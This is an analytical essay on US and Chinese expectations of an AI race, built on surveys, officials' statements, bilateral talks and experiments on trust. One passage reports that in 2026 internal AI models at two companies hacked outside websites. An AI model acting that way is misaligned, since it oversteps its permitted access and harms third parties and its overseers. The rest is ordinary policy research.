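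Edelman's figures measure how people feel about AI. They don't show whether those people expect the United States to race. An engineer in Shenzhen who likes chatbots could be certain that the United States is racing to build something far more powerful, while another who dislikes them could think that American public opinion will soon force companies there to slow down.

Enthusiasm for AI can still affect the choice between racing and restraint, because it affects the payoffs. In the earlier example, the danger of a race lowered how likely the rival's restraint had to be for a person to choose restraint too, from two thirds to one half. Suppose a Chinese and an American respondent both put that likelihood at 60 percent, but only the American sees the danger. The American would choose restraint and the Chinese respondent would race, although they trust each other equally. Because Chinese respondents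 worry less about AI than Americans do, the same level of distrust may do more to sustain a race in China.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which reports a December 2025 experiment in seven countries, supports the same conclusion. About 2,000 people in each country chose between pairs of proposed AI rules. The rules differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies wrote them, and whether they were national or international. Chinese respondents' support for regulation in general was among the highest of the seven countries. But their preference for safety over innovation was small enough that it could be due to chance, while respondents in the other six countries clearly preferred safety.

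China was also the only country where people preferred national rules to international ones. Americans had no clear preference, and the other five publics wanted international rules. The study's explanation is that people in the two leading AI powers think more like competitors. Chinese respondents may also trust their own government, or doubt that foreign governments would follow common rules. Only that doubt would be pessimism about a rival, and the experiment had no question that could separate it from the other explanations.

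### How Chinese people respond to American moves

Chinese attitudes on trade and visas give some idea of whether people there would want to match US actions. In CISS's 2025 survey, 85 percent supported countermeasures when the United States raises tariffs. The most common reason was to protect national dignity, and around 70 percent wanted leverage in negotiations. On visas, Zeller and colleagues found less support for retaliation. Forty percent wanted China to match American restrictions on Chinese students and workers, 32 percent wanted to leave China's policy as it was, and 28 percent wanted to encourage more Americans to come.

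Some Chinese people also seem to respond to concessions. On May 12, 2025, during the telephone survey, the two governments announced a deal to reduce tariffs. Kafura and colleagues compared people interviewed before and after the announcement. The share who called the United States a friend rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the share who wanted a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18 to 28 percent. The people reached later may have differed in other ways, and both sides made concessions, so this doesn't show how the public would respond if the United States held back alone. But if a tariff deal can change opinion within weeks, a visible American slowdown in AI might too.

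The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* comes closest of these surveys to measuring an expectation about American conduct, and it is also about trade. It draws on the same 2,506 respondents as Zeller and colleagues, nearly three quarters of whom called the United States a security threat. According to the Carter Center, the Chinese public nevertheless expects the United States to treat China as an equal trading partner, and many say this is because a trade conflict would be too damaging for both sides. People can expect this without trusting the United States, as long as they think it knows its own interests. The same reasoning could apply to a dangerous race in AI, but nobody seems to have asked Chinese respondents whether they believe it does.

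## What experts, AI researchers and political leaders expect

Company heads, officials and their specialist advisers have far more say than the public over whether a country races. The evidence doesn't show that they are more pessimistic than the public about the rival, partly because the main surveys of experts don't include a question about what China or the United States would do if the other held back. They cover related subjects, such as whether countries will agree on rules for AI or whether an arms race could lead to war. The bluntest claims about Chinese restraint come from public statements by American officials, who can have reasons to make such claims whether or not they believe them.

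### Foreign-policy experts

Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports the results of a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. CFR emailed its members and a network of foreign-policy institutes abroad to ask how AI would change the world order by 2035. Between April 30 and June 16, 2026, it received 362 responses, of which 237 were complete.

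The survey had two main questions, each answered on a slider from 0 to 100. The first was how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI, from two or three to dozens. Forty-six percent expected capability to stay concentrated, and 54 percent expected it to spread. Only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60.

The second question was how coherent international rules on AI would be. A high score meant that all major countries would follow common, enforced rules, and a low score meant that each would run its own competing system. More than 80 percent of the experts gave a score below 50, and the median was 29.

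The slider behind that 29 measured how coherent the rules would be, not how likely China or any other country was to follow them. An expert who was sure that Washington and Beijing would sign and keep a narrow deal, while Europe and India went their own ways, might well have chosen 29. So might one who expected China to sign any agreement and the United States to sign none.

The first question also affects how much a deal between the United States and China would be worth. If dozens of countries and companies can build the most advanced AI, the two could both hold back and still face the dangers of a race among everyone else. That would lower R, the payoff from joint restraint in the earlier table. Just over half of the experts expected that kind of world, so some of them could doubt the value of a deal even if they expected China to keep it.

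In its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR asked experts what would most likely have driven a binding framework if one emerged by 2035. The most common answer was a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, but respondents could choose it while thinking that no framework would ever emerge. CFR also asked how likely a binding treaty with verification was by 2035. Brandt and Segal don't discuss the answers, and even a low figure wouldn't show which government the experts expected to refuse.

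CFR's respondents also had limited contact with these decisions. Of the 232 who described themselves, 12 percent (about 28 people) worked for a national government and 10 percent worked in AI laboratories or infrastructure. Eighty-four percent were based in North America and 3 percent (about seven people) in East Asia and the Pacific. Among those who gave their age, 41 percent were 65 or older. Brandt and Segal present the results as experts' expectations and don't claim the sample represents any wider group.

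### AI researchers

AI researchers once seemed much less worried about competition with China than the American public was. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Each was given five issues at random from a list of 13 and rated how important it was for "tech companies and governments" to manage them carefully over the next ten years. Reducing the risks of US-China competition over AI scored 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 3, clearly the lowest of the 13. The American public had given it 2.52 in 2018.

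Zhang and colleagues warn that the wording may have produced this result. Researchers could have thought the risks were real but doubted that efforts by technology companies and governments to manage them would work. If so, people with opposite expectations of China could have given the same low score, some because they saw no race and others because they saw one and thought nobody could stop it.

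Researchers who had taken their first degree in China rated the issue at 2.26, those who had studied in the United States at 1.90 and those who had studied in Europe at 1.59. The gap between the first two groups could be due to chance. Those two groups differed more clearly in trust. Researchers who had studied in the United States trusted the Chinese government, the Chinese military and three Chinese technology companies less than those who had studied in China did, but they also trusted Western companies less.

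The survey dates from the autumn of 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and very few respondents worked in China. It is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that technical experts see the rivalry as the public does, or that their views have not changed since.

A later survey, reported in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), came closer to the subject of an arms race. In October 2023, 120 authors of machine-learning papers and 400 registered American voters answered questions about 18 dangers from advanced AI. For one, they estimated the likelihood that "an advanced AI arms race between the United States and China" would lead to direct military conflict between the two within a decade or two. Across the 18 dangers taken together, voters gave higher probabilities than the experts and expected more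 harm.

The arms-race question takes the race as given, so a high answer would show pessimism about war but little about whether the respondent expected restraint. Someone certain that neither side would ever slow down could still answer 2 percent because they thought nuclear weapons made war between them unlikely. The slider also started at zero, which may have pulled answers down in both groups. The experts may have been unusual, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers, offered each $50 for ten minutes, and got 120 responses.

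Voters were also more likely than experts to want to slow AI down, while experts were more likely to want to maintain or accelerate its pace. That fits the experts' lower estimates of danger, which would also give them a higher belief threshold. A researcher might need more confidence than a worried voter that China would hold back before choosing restraint.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. In its May and June 2026 survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70 percent, and the public 35 percent.

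This reverses the pattern of 2023. One reason could be that AI changed a great deal in less than three years. Another is that the panel's experts include economists and people who work on AI policy, who may see more danger than researchers who publish conference papers. The questions also differed, since this one concerned a single, fairly modest threshold of harm and the earlier one covered everything from job losses to extinction. These differences make it hard to say whether experts in general fear AI more than the public does.

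The same experts thought faster progress would make AI more dangerous. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1 percent if progress up to 2030 was slow and 5 percent if it was rapid. Someone who believes this has a reason to want both countries to slow down. But rapid progress doesn't require a race, since one company with no rivals could also move fast.

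The panel did forecast one kind of government restraint. The median expert saw a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A government could do that without slowing the development of the next system, and the question left out China. (An earlier survey of the panel covered security and geopolitics and may have come closer.)

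### How experts compare with the public

Few surveys have asked experts and the public the same question. The comparisons below are the closest available, and only the first mentions China.

| Question | Experts | US public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of managing the risks of US-China competition over AI (0 to 3) | 1.77 | 2.52 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Trust in the US military to shape AI in the public interest (0 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.56 | Zhang and colleagues |
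| Trust in the United Nations to do so (0 to 3) | 1.74 | 1.06 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Likelihood of 18 dangers from AI | Lower | Higher | Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
| International bodies and agreements should manage AI's risks | More than half | More than half | Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
| Chance of a major harmful event caused by AI by 2050 | 62% | 35% | *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* |

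Because the researchers trust the United Nations, they may find it easier to imagine inspectors checking a limit on AI, and so might put more faith in a verified agreement than in a promise from Beijing. The public's greater trust in the American military might make it less inclined to rely on such an agreement. But the trust figures are averages from 2018 and 2019, and nobody asked respondents whether their trust in these institutions affected their views on AI agreements.

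Surveys of elites in both countries are rarer still. Carnegie Endowment's *Perception and Misperception in American and Chinese Views of the Other* (2015) analyzed surveys of the public and elites in the United States and China on various security issues, well before AI was a major one. Americans and Chinese differed widely on what each country was like. Yet individuals who thought their own country exceptional did not necessarily think badly of the other, and the report concluded that credible American reassurance might be well received by Chinese officials, even those who strongly believe in Chinese exceptionalism. If that still holds, Chinese officials may be receptive to signs of American restraint even though Chinese respondents place high trust in their own country.

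Carnegie also found that American supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement of the time, had very low trust in China and wanted much tougher economic and military policies toward it. By contrast, in the more recent result on military AI, trust in the rival made no measurable difference. Perhaps distrust affects people's views on China policy more than their views on which weapons are acceptable.

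Surveys of officials or Chinese AI specialists on these questions may exist, but they have received little attention. In July 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* was still proposing a survey of AI experts in both countries. It would cover which risks they see and how to address them, but not what they expect either government to do.

### Company heads who would slow down together

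According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed in a conversation at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would favor a slower pace, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Their comments suggest that they would slow down if their rivals did too.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, describes that summer's events at leading AI companies. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites. They paused training, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to pace AI development, and both companies endorsed it. Anthropic said the world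 would benefit from a verifiable way to coordinate the pace. By early September, neither company had begun a formal pause.

The company heads' pessimism may reflect worry about American rivals as well as China, because the American companies are also racing one another. Even if China had no AI industry, OpenAI would have reason to worry that Anthropic or Google would ignore a pause. A survey that asked company heads separately about American and Chinese competitors could show how much of their pessimism concerns each.

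### What American leaders say about China

The clearest public claim about Chinese conduct came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China on AI. On September 8, 2026, he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. Taken at face value, this means he sees almost no chance that China would pause if the United States did, and he gives that as the reason for racing.

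Bessent's second argument does not depend on predicting China's conduct. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him as saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". That claim concerns S, the payoff from holding back alone, which can affect the decision as much as pessimism about China does. If S in the earlier table fell from 0 to −18, the belief threshold would rise from 67 to 95 percent, so an official with those payoffs who thought China was 90 percent likely to honor a pause would still race.

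A few days later, President Trump rejected a slowdown for a different reason. On September 13, the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for one, Trump told a reporter in Ireland who asked about the idea that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also thought winning would help deal with the risks. On September 26, after three days of meetings with Xi Jinping in Washington, he said the country would not be "putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" such as climate change, and said he would rather not cooperate with China because "we're leading by a lot".

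Bessent's first argument would no longer hold if China could convince him that it would pause. Trump talks as if he would race whatever China did. His argument would still hold if China paused, because someone who wants to win would have even more to gain from racing against a rival that had stopped.

Trump's claim to a large lead is also in tension with his conclusion. A country that is far ahead can safely slow down for a while even if its rival doesn't, so a lead usually makes restraint safer. It justifies refusing to slow down only if one values the lead itself or thinks there is little danger to avoid. Few Americans in Pew's June survey shared his confidence.

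These interpretations are based on a few remarks to reporters, and people rarely state their full preferences in such settings. Trump also said in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", but he didn't specify which.

### The dialogue between the two governments

American leaders were rejecting a pause, but when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The two governments had held only one previous meeting of this kind, in May 2024. Later that year, they agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Bessent said the new talks would aim to keep powerful models from reaching non-state actors, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which also collects comments that Chinese specialists published around the time of the visit.

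At the September summit the two sides agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) says both governments confirmed. They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

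On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, after another summit in Shenzhen, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue as a whole does not commit either side to slow down.

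The agreements are weak evidence against total distrust, because a government that expected the other to break every promise would have little reason to set up an incident channel. But neither side gives up much by making them. Neither military wants to give a machine control of its nuclear weapons, and a country can report accidents to its rival without slowing its own AI development. Almost any state would take these steps, so they are not costly signals of the kind Kydd described.

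The channel could still make restraint easier if it reduced the chance that one side would misread a peaceful move as hostile. It might prevent the sort of misreading that Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua, describes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She warns that one side could mistake a technical failure in the other's AI for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

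### What Chinese specialists said

The Chinese specialists quoted in May welcomed talks but hoped for only limited cooperation. Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggested exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the nuclear agreement, but thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unachievable. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world toward effective governance of AI.

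Cai Cuihong of Fudan University came closest to saying what she expected of the United States. She said China would not accept a passive role in rules that Washington had defined alone, and that AI security should not become an all-purpose excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Her worry resembles the belief, shared by most of the Chinese public, that the United States is trying to contain China. People with that belief may fear US safety proposals more than they fear that the US will cheat.

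China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, published a sharper post, which many observers took as a statement of Beijing's conditions for the talks. According to the Center for American Progress, the post called on the two sides to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. It also said that before the United States talked about rules, it had to prove that they would bind its own companies. This demand for assurance suggests, or is meant to suggest, that Beijing doubts whether Washington would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI the limits it wants for Chinese laboratories.

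By September Xiao was more worried. She wrote that mistrust had grown alongside agreement on safety, and that each side's restrictions on the other's technology could start a cycle of escalation, as in the security dilemma. She criticized both governments, saying that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while it expanded sanctions and export controls, and that Beijing had asked for serious technical talks without publishing an agenda.

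None of these specialists predicted in their published comments that the United States would slow down, or that it would refuse to slow down if China did. Their audience includes their own government, so their comments show which positions people can take publicly in Chinese policy circles. Those positions seem to include support for a good deal of cooperation.

### Belief, bargaining or justification

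Survey respondents usually answer anonymously and gain nothing from their answers. A Treasury secretary, by contrast, speaks to voters, companies, allies and Beijing at once, and saying "the Chinese won't pause" could serve a purpose with each of them.

He may believe it. But it would also be a sensible opening position if he hoped for a mutual slowdown, because offering to stop first would give away what China might make concessions to get. Bessent seems to see the American lead as this kind of leverage. In a speech on June 23, he called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. He added that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead, so the United States had to keep its lead, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) in *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026).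 A negotiator who thought this would publicly refuse to pause even if he privately put the chance of Chinese restraint at 70 percent.

The third possibility is that officials cite China to justify a policy they favor for other reasons. An administration that opposes regulation on economic or ideological grounds can use the claim to persuade people who would not accept those grounds, whether or not anyone in the government has thought hard about what Beijing would do. Critics who see the AI race as mainly a Western story suspect that many American statements are made for this purpose.

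By early October, Bessent was calling greater cooperation with China desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026), though he still criticized alarm about AI. This change in his public line doesn't settle the matter. He could have learned something about Chinese intentions at the September summit, or come away with a new agreement to defend. He could also have held both views all along, since a person can want to exchange testing methods with a rival he never expects to stop.

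Governments' actions are often better evidence than their statements, and American actions didn't match the claim that any restraint was impossible. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration had already used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and had gotten OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, while its framework exempted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The government that said it couldn't pause had therefore restrained its own companies more than their Chinese rivals, presumably because it thought the dangers justified a short delay. Delaying a product for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development, but it suggests that officials don't treat every lost week as a disaster.

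A government's actions can also undercut its friendly statements. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Making that call required no concession from him. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the improved relations. A Chinese official trying to judge whether the United States would restrain itself would probably learn more from Trump's opposition to global rules and the chip curbs than from the agreement on military AI.

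Private accounts could help to show whether people believe what they say in public or say it to bargain. Minutes, memoirs and unofficial meetings between experts from the two countries, known as Track II dialogues, have fewer audiences than a press conference. Bessent's public remark would look like a bargaining position if he told his staff that China might well accept a verified pause, and more like a belief if he told them the same thing he told reporters. Xiao says Track II dialogues already cover many of the technical problems, but that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. She wants places where they can disagree without putting their future travel or their institutions at risk, which implies that some of them now hold back.

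Private statements can be misleading too. Altman's reported private warning to US intelligence officials about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" may have been a sales pitch. People who attend Track II meetings are likely to believe in cooperation already, and the public usually learns what they said from someone with views of their own.

### A policy most voters did not ask for

American policy has not followed public opinion on the pace of AI. In September 2026, when most Americans told pollsters that companies should stop or slow down, the president ruled out a slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive, and expected no significant safety law or global cooperation before a major incident.

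Leaders and voters seem to differ more in what they want and how much danger they see than in what they expect of China. Most voters had no trust in Chinese compliance in 2024, so it is hard to believe that leaders expect worse. Most adults in the Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, while Trump told reporters that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". A president who sees so little danger and wants above all to win has little reason to choose restraint, even if he trusts China.

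Elites are also divided. Garekar reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, while Trump and his allies called the fears overblown or self-serving. Both groups have access to much the same information about China. Averaging their survey answers would hide the disagreement that matters most for policy, because the president can block a national slowdown and the company heads can't order their competitors to slow down.

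## Whether pessimism about the rival can be changed

People who favor racing because they expect the rival to race could change their minds if they came to think the rival was more likely to hold back, which raises q, or if they came to see a race as more dangerous, which lowers the belief threshold. Only two of the relevant experiments are about AI, and one had 42 participants. The rest are about security in general or trade. Arguments mostly did little to change how people saw the other country, while the other country's conduct had more effect. Nobody seems to have tested how people respond when a rival holds back on AI.

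### Two experiments about AI

In their survey of Americans for the Center for the Governance of AI, Zhang and Dafoe told all respondents that leading analysts believed the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. The first quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all.

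Respondents then rated how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

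Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, and its readers were more likely to see investment and cooperation as alternatives. The official's call to outpace China changed little. By contrast, support for fast development rose 14 points during the 2024 poll that raised the subject of China, but that poll had no comparison group. Zhang and Dafoe's comparison group had also just read that a race was beginning, so the official's article may not have added much.

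It is unclear why Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not. The appeal to common humanity may have distracted readers from the danger of war. The difference could also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and even if no article had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one statistically significant result by the usual test.

The Musk article was about the danger of a race, not whether China could be trusted. If it worked, it probably did so by lowering readers' belief threshold. A reader could turn against an arms buildup without becoming more hopeful about China.

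The other AI experiment was a pilot with 42 people from the Telegram channel of an online forum. About half first read a fictional crisis in which they were the American president. China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, and China was about to give the AI control of the country's systems, including the military. All the president's advisers recommended an immediate strike, and 38 percent of these readers authorized one. All 42 participants estimated the likelihood of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China in the next 100 years.

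| Event | Without the crisis story | With the crisis story |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI labs and data centers | 23% | 28% |
| A robust pause in AI development by both countries | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moves to a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher among those who had read about the crisis. A combined test gave a p-value of 0.04, so a result this strong would occur about one time in 25 if the story had no effect. But with only 42 participants, the pilot does little more than justify a larger experiment. If individual answers typically differed from the average by 25 points, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of 21 would be about 15 points either way, more than any of the increases. The same people answered all four questions,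 so a few unusually hopeful participants in one group could have raised every figure. The 38 percent who authorized a strike were only about eight people.

### Arguments for fearing the rival less

The most direct attempt to reason people out of the security dilemma is by Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* They ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. Respondents thought about one of four considerations that scholars believe should make rivals less afraid of each other:

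- Observers can sometimes distinguish weapons for defense from weapons for attack, so a country can protect itself without alarming others.
- Countries that depend on each other economically have more to lose from a conflict.
- Nuclear weapons make a country very hard to conquer, so it has less to fear from a rival's other forces.
- The security dilemma works in both directions, so one's own precautions can look threatening too.

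None of these considerations easily reduced the sense of threat. Bell and Quek conclude that their results support scholars who think the security dilemma is relatively hard to resolve, at least between these two countries. The first consideration would probably help even less with AI, because people can use a model that finds software flaws either to fix them or to exploit them.

However, a reminder is a weak test of whether people can change their minds. Most adults already know that the two countries trade and have nuclear weapons, so those who still fear China are unlikely to feel safer after hearing it again. Both waves also predate the recent warming in American opinion of China, and they measured how threatened people felt rather than what they expected from an agreement.

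Economic ties did make a difference in a smaller experiment, in which 127 American adults watched real CNN interviews with experts that described the economic relationship with China in either more positive or more negative terms. Participants who saw the positive version made fewer preemptive strikes against Chinese opponents, but not against Japanese ones. Those who saw the negative version became angrier about China's rise and made more strikes. A televised expert may be more persuasive than a reminder in a questionnaire, or behavior in an experiment may change more easily than a sense of threat. With so few participants, the result could also be a fluke.

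News reports also changed how Chinese respondents rated the United States in the Tsinghua think tank's 2025 survey, but those ratings measured only general warmth.

### Seeing things from the other side

Taking the rival's point of view might help people see how their own country's precautions look to the other side, but in a survey experiment in the United States and China, it often shifted their policy preferences toward escalation instead of cooperation. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024), which reports the experiment, also found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both publics, especially among the Chinese. A summary in *Faculty members*, on the website of the University of Hong Kong, where Quek teaches, adds that perspective taking can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat.

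The effect depended on what people already believed about the adversary, so the same action by the rival could lead one person to escalate and another to de-escalate. Suppose two Americans hear that China is building a huge data center, and both try to imagine why. One already thinks Beijing is afraid of being cut off from foreign technology, and imagines it is protecting itself. The other already thinks Beijing wants to dominate, imagines it is preparing to do so, and may end up more worried than before.

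In a related experiment, reported in *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves found that trying to see things from someone else's perspective made only Americans with particular party leanings more cooperative.

Part of the problem may be that people are bad at guessing how others see a threat. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells 2024) tested this with 839 Americans, using the issues of climate change and illegal immigration rather than China. Half of the participants rated how much one of the issues threatened them in nine ways, such as physical harm or financial loss. The other half guessed the ratings of people worried about that issue. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of plausible answers from people at least moderately concerned, and compared the participants' accuracy with that of 500 sets of random answers.

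On average, the guessers did better than chance, but only because of those who thought the issue was as dangerous as the worried people did. Guessers who saw little danger were accurate less often than random answers would have been. They seemed to be trying, since their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. Landau-Wells infers that they had the wrong picture of the worried people. Sharing a party or ideology mattered less than sharing the belief in the danger. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not help.

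People could make the same kind of mistake about AI, although this experiment involved no rival and no foreign country. An official who thinks warnings about AI are a hoax may be unable to imagine that a Chinese safety proposal comes from fear, and may look for a hidden purpose instead. The Chinese experts who saw the American call for a slowdown as another form of containment may have made a similar mistake, or they may have been right. Either way, trying harder to imagine the other side's motives might not help.

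*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a psychology review for the US Army War College, recommends that security officials practice "perspective seeking" as well as perspective taking. This means looking for information that could prove their assumptions about China wrong, and updating their beliefs when they find it. Abbe also warns that time pressure and fatigue make people settle on a judgment quickly and avoid reopening it. If officials believe they are in a race, the time pressure may keep them from checking whether that is true.

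### How much trust a gesture can buy

The laboratory game by Yoder and Haynes is the best test of whether good conduct builds trust between players who might both prefer to cooperate. At Purdue University, 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, played many two-round games with random partners. Each game randomly assigned every player a type, either benign or hostile. Players knew their own type but knew only the probability that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

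Benign players had the payoffs of an assurance game. In the second round, they earned $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents for defecting against a cooperator, 33 cents if both defected, and nothing for cooperating with a defector. Their belief threshold was therefore one half. Hostile players earned the most by defecting against a cooperator. The first round had the same structure, but its stakes ranged from a fifth of the second round's to twice as much. It gave players a chance to show whether they were benign or hostile.

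The gestures increased trust more when the first-round stakes were higher. When those stakes were a fifth of the second-round stakes, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so cooperation revealed little. When they were double the second-round stakes, benign players made nearly 85 percent of the cooperative moves, but many benign players did not dare to cooperate. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate.

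Even then, they cooperated far less than the theory predicted. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and starting odds, two benign players should always have cooperated in the second round. The highest rate at any level of stakes was just over 40 percent. When the odds of a benign partner were two thirds, the highest rate was 54 percent. When they were one third, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at moderate stakes. (These figures require both players to cooperate. If the two chose independently, 54 percent of pairs would mean that about 73 percent of individuals cooperated.)

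Much of this caution lowered players' expected earnings. When the odds were two thirds and the first-round stakes were 0.6 times the second, a benign player could expect 91 cents from cooperating at first and 65 cents from defecting. Yet benign players defected 43 percent of the time in situations where cooperating had the higher expected payoff. Those who defected also learned less from what their partners did. Their trust rose by 19 percentage points after they saw a partner cooperate, compared with 25 points for those who had cooperated themselves. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators.

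Yoder and Haynes think experienced policymakers might behave more rationally than students and respond more to gestures. But governments usually decide in groups, which may have the opposite effect. In an experiment that Kertzer ran with three colleagues, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when given new information.

Powers and Strange (2023), in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, described an invented, undemocratic rising power to staff at American foreign-policy think tanks and to members of the public. They varied whether its foreign aid and investment followed existing international norms, and whether it said it was satisfied with the international order. Following the norms generally reduced the sense of threat more than reassuring statements did, but when the country followed them, such statements could reduce the threat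 substantially further. The experts and the public responded similarly. That fits Kertzer's comparison of 162 pairs of experimental results, which found that political scientists overstate how differently elites and ordinary citizens make decisions.

People bring more preconceptions to real countries than to invented ones. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) found that people tended to accept information that fitted their existing beliefs and dismiss information that did not, even when it came from costly signals. In another of Quek's experiments, listed by HKU, people who had made a sacrifice to show their resolve expected it to impress the other side more than it did. That experiment was about threats, but a country that gave up something valuable to show restraint could be disappointed in the same way.

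Starting beliefs matter even if people respond to evidence perfectly. Suppose a trustworthy rival would restrain itself in the end, and trustworthy rivals make a certain gesture twice as often as untrustworthy ones. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the rival was trustworthy should raise that estimate to 67 percent after seeing the gesture, which just reaches the two-thirds threshold in the earlier table. Someone who started at 20 percent should raise it only to 33 percent. To bring that person to the threshold, the gesture would have to be eight times as common among trustworthy rivals as among untrustworthy ones. A gesture that persuades moderate skeptics could therefore leave deeply distrustful people in favor of racing.

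### What the public would think of a first move

In April and May 2023, researchers tested how people react when one country makes the first concession, though the subject was tariffs rather than AI. They asked 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese to imagine a trade war in 2025 that was costly to both countries. Either the United States or China began by removing tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. The other country then removed tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods in return, or refused to remove any. Respondents then said whether they approved of how their own country had handled the situation.

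| Response to the first move | Americans, when the US moved first | Chinese, when China moved first | Americans, when the US responded | Chinese, when China responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 77% | 76% | 67% | 79% |
| $100 billion | 79% | 76% | 72% | 77% |
| $50 billion | 63% | 67% | 69% | 84% |
| Nothing | 60% | 63% | 45% | 70% |

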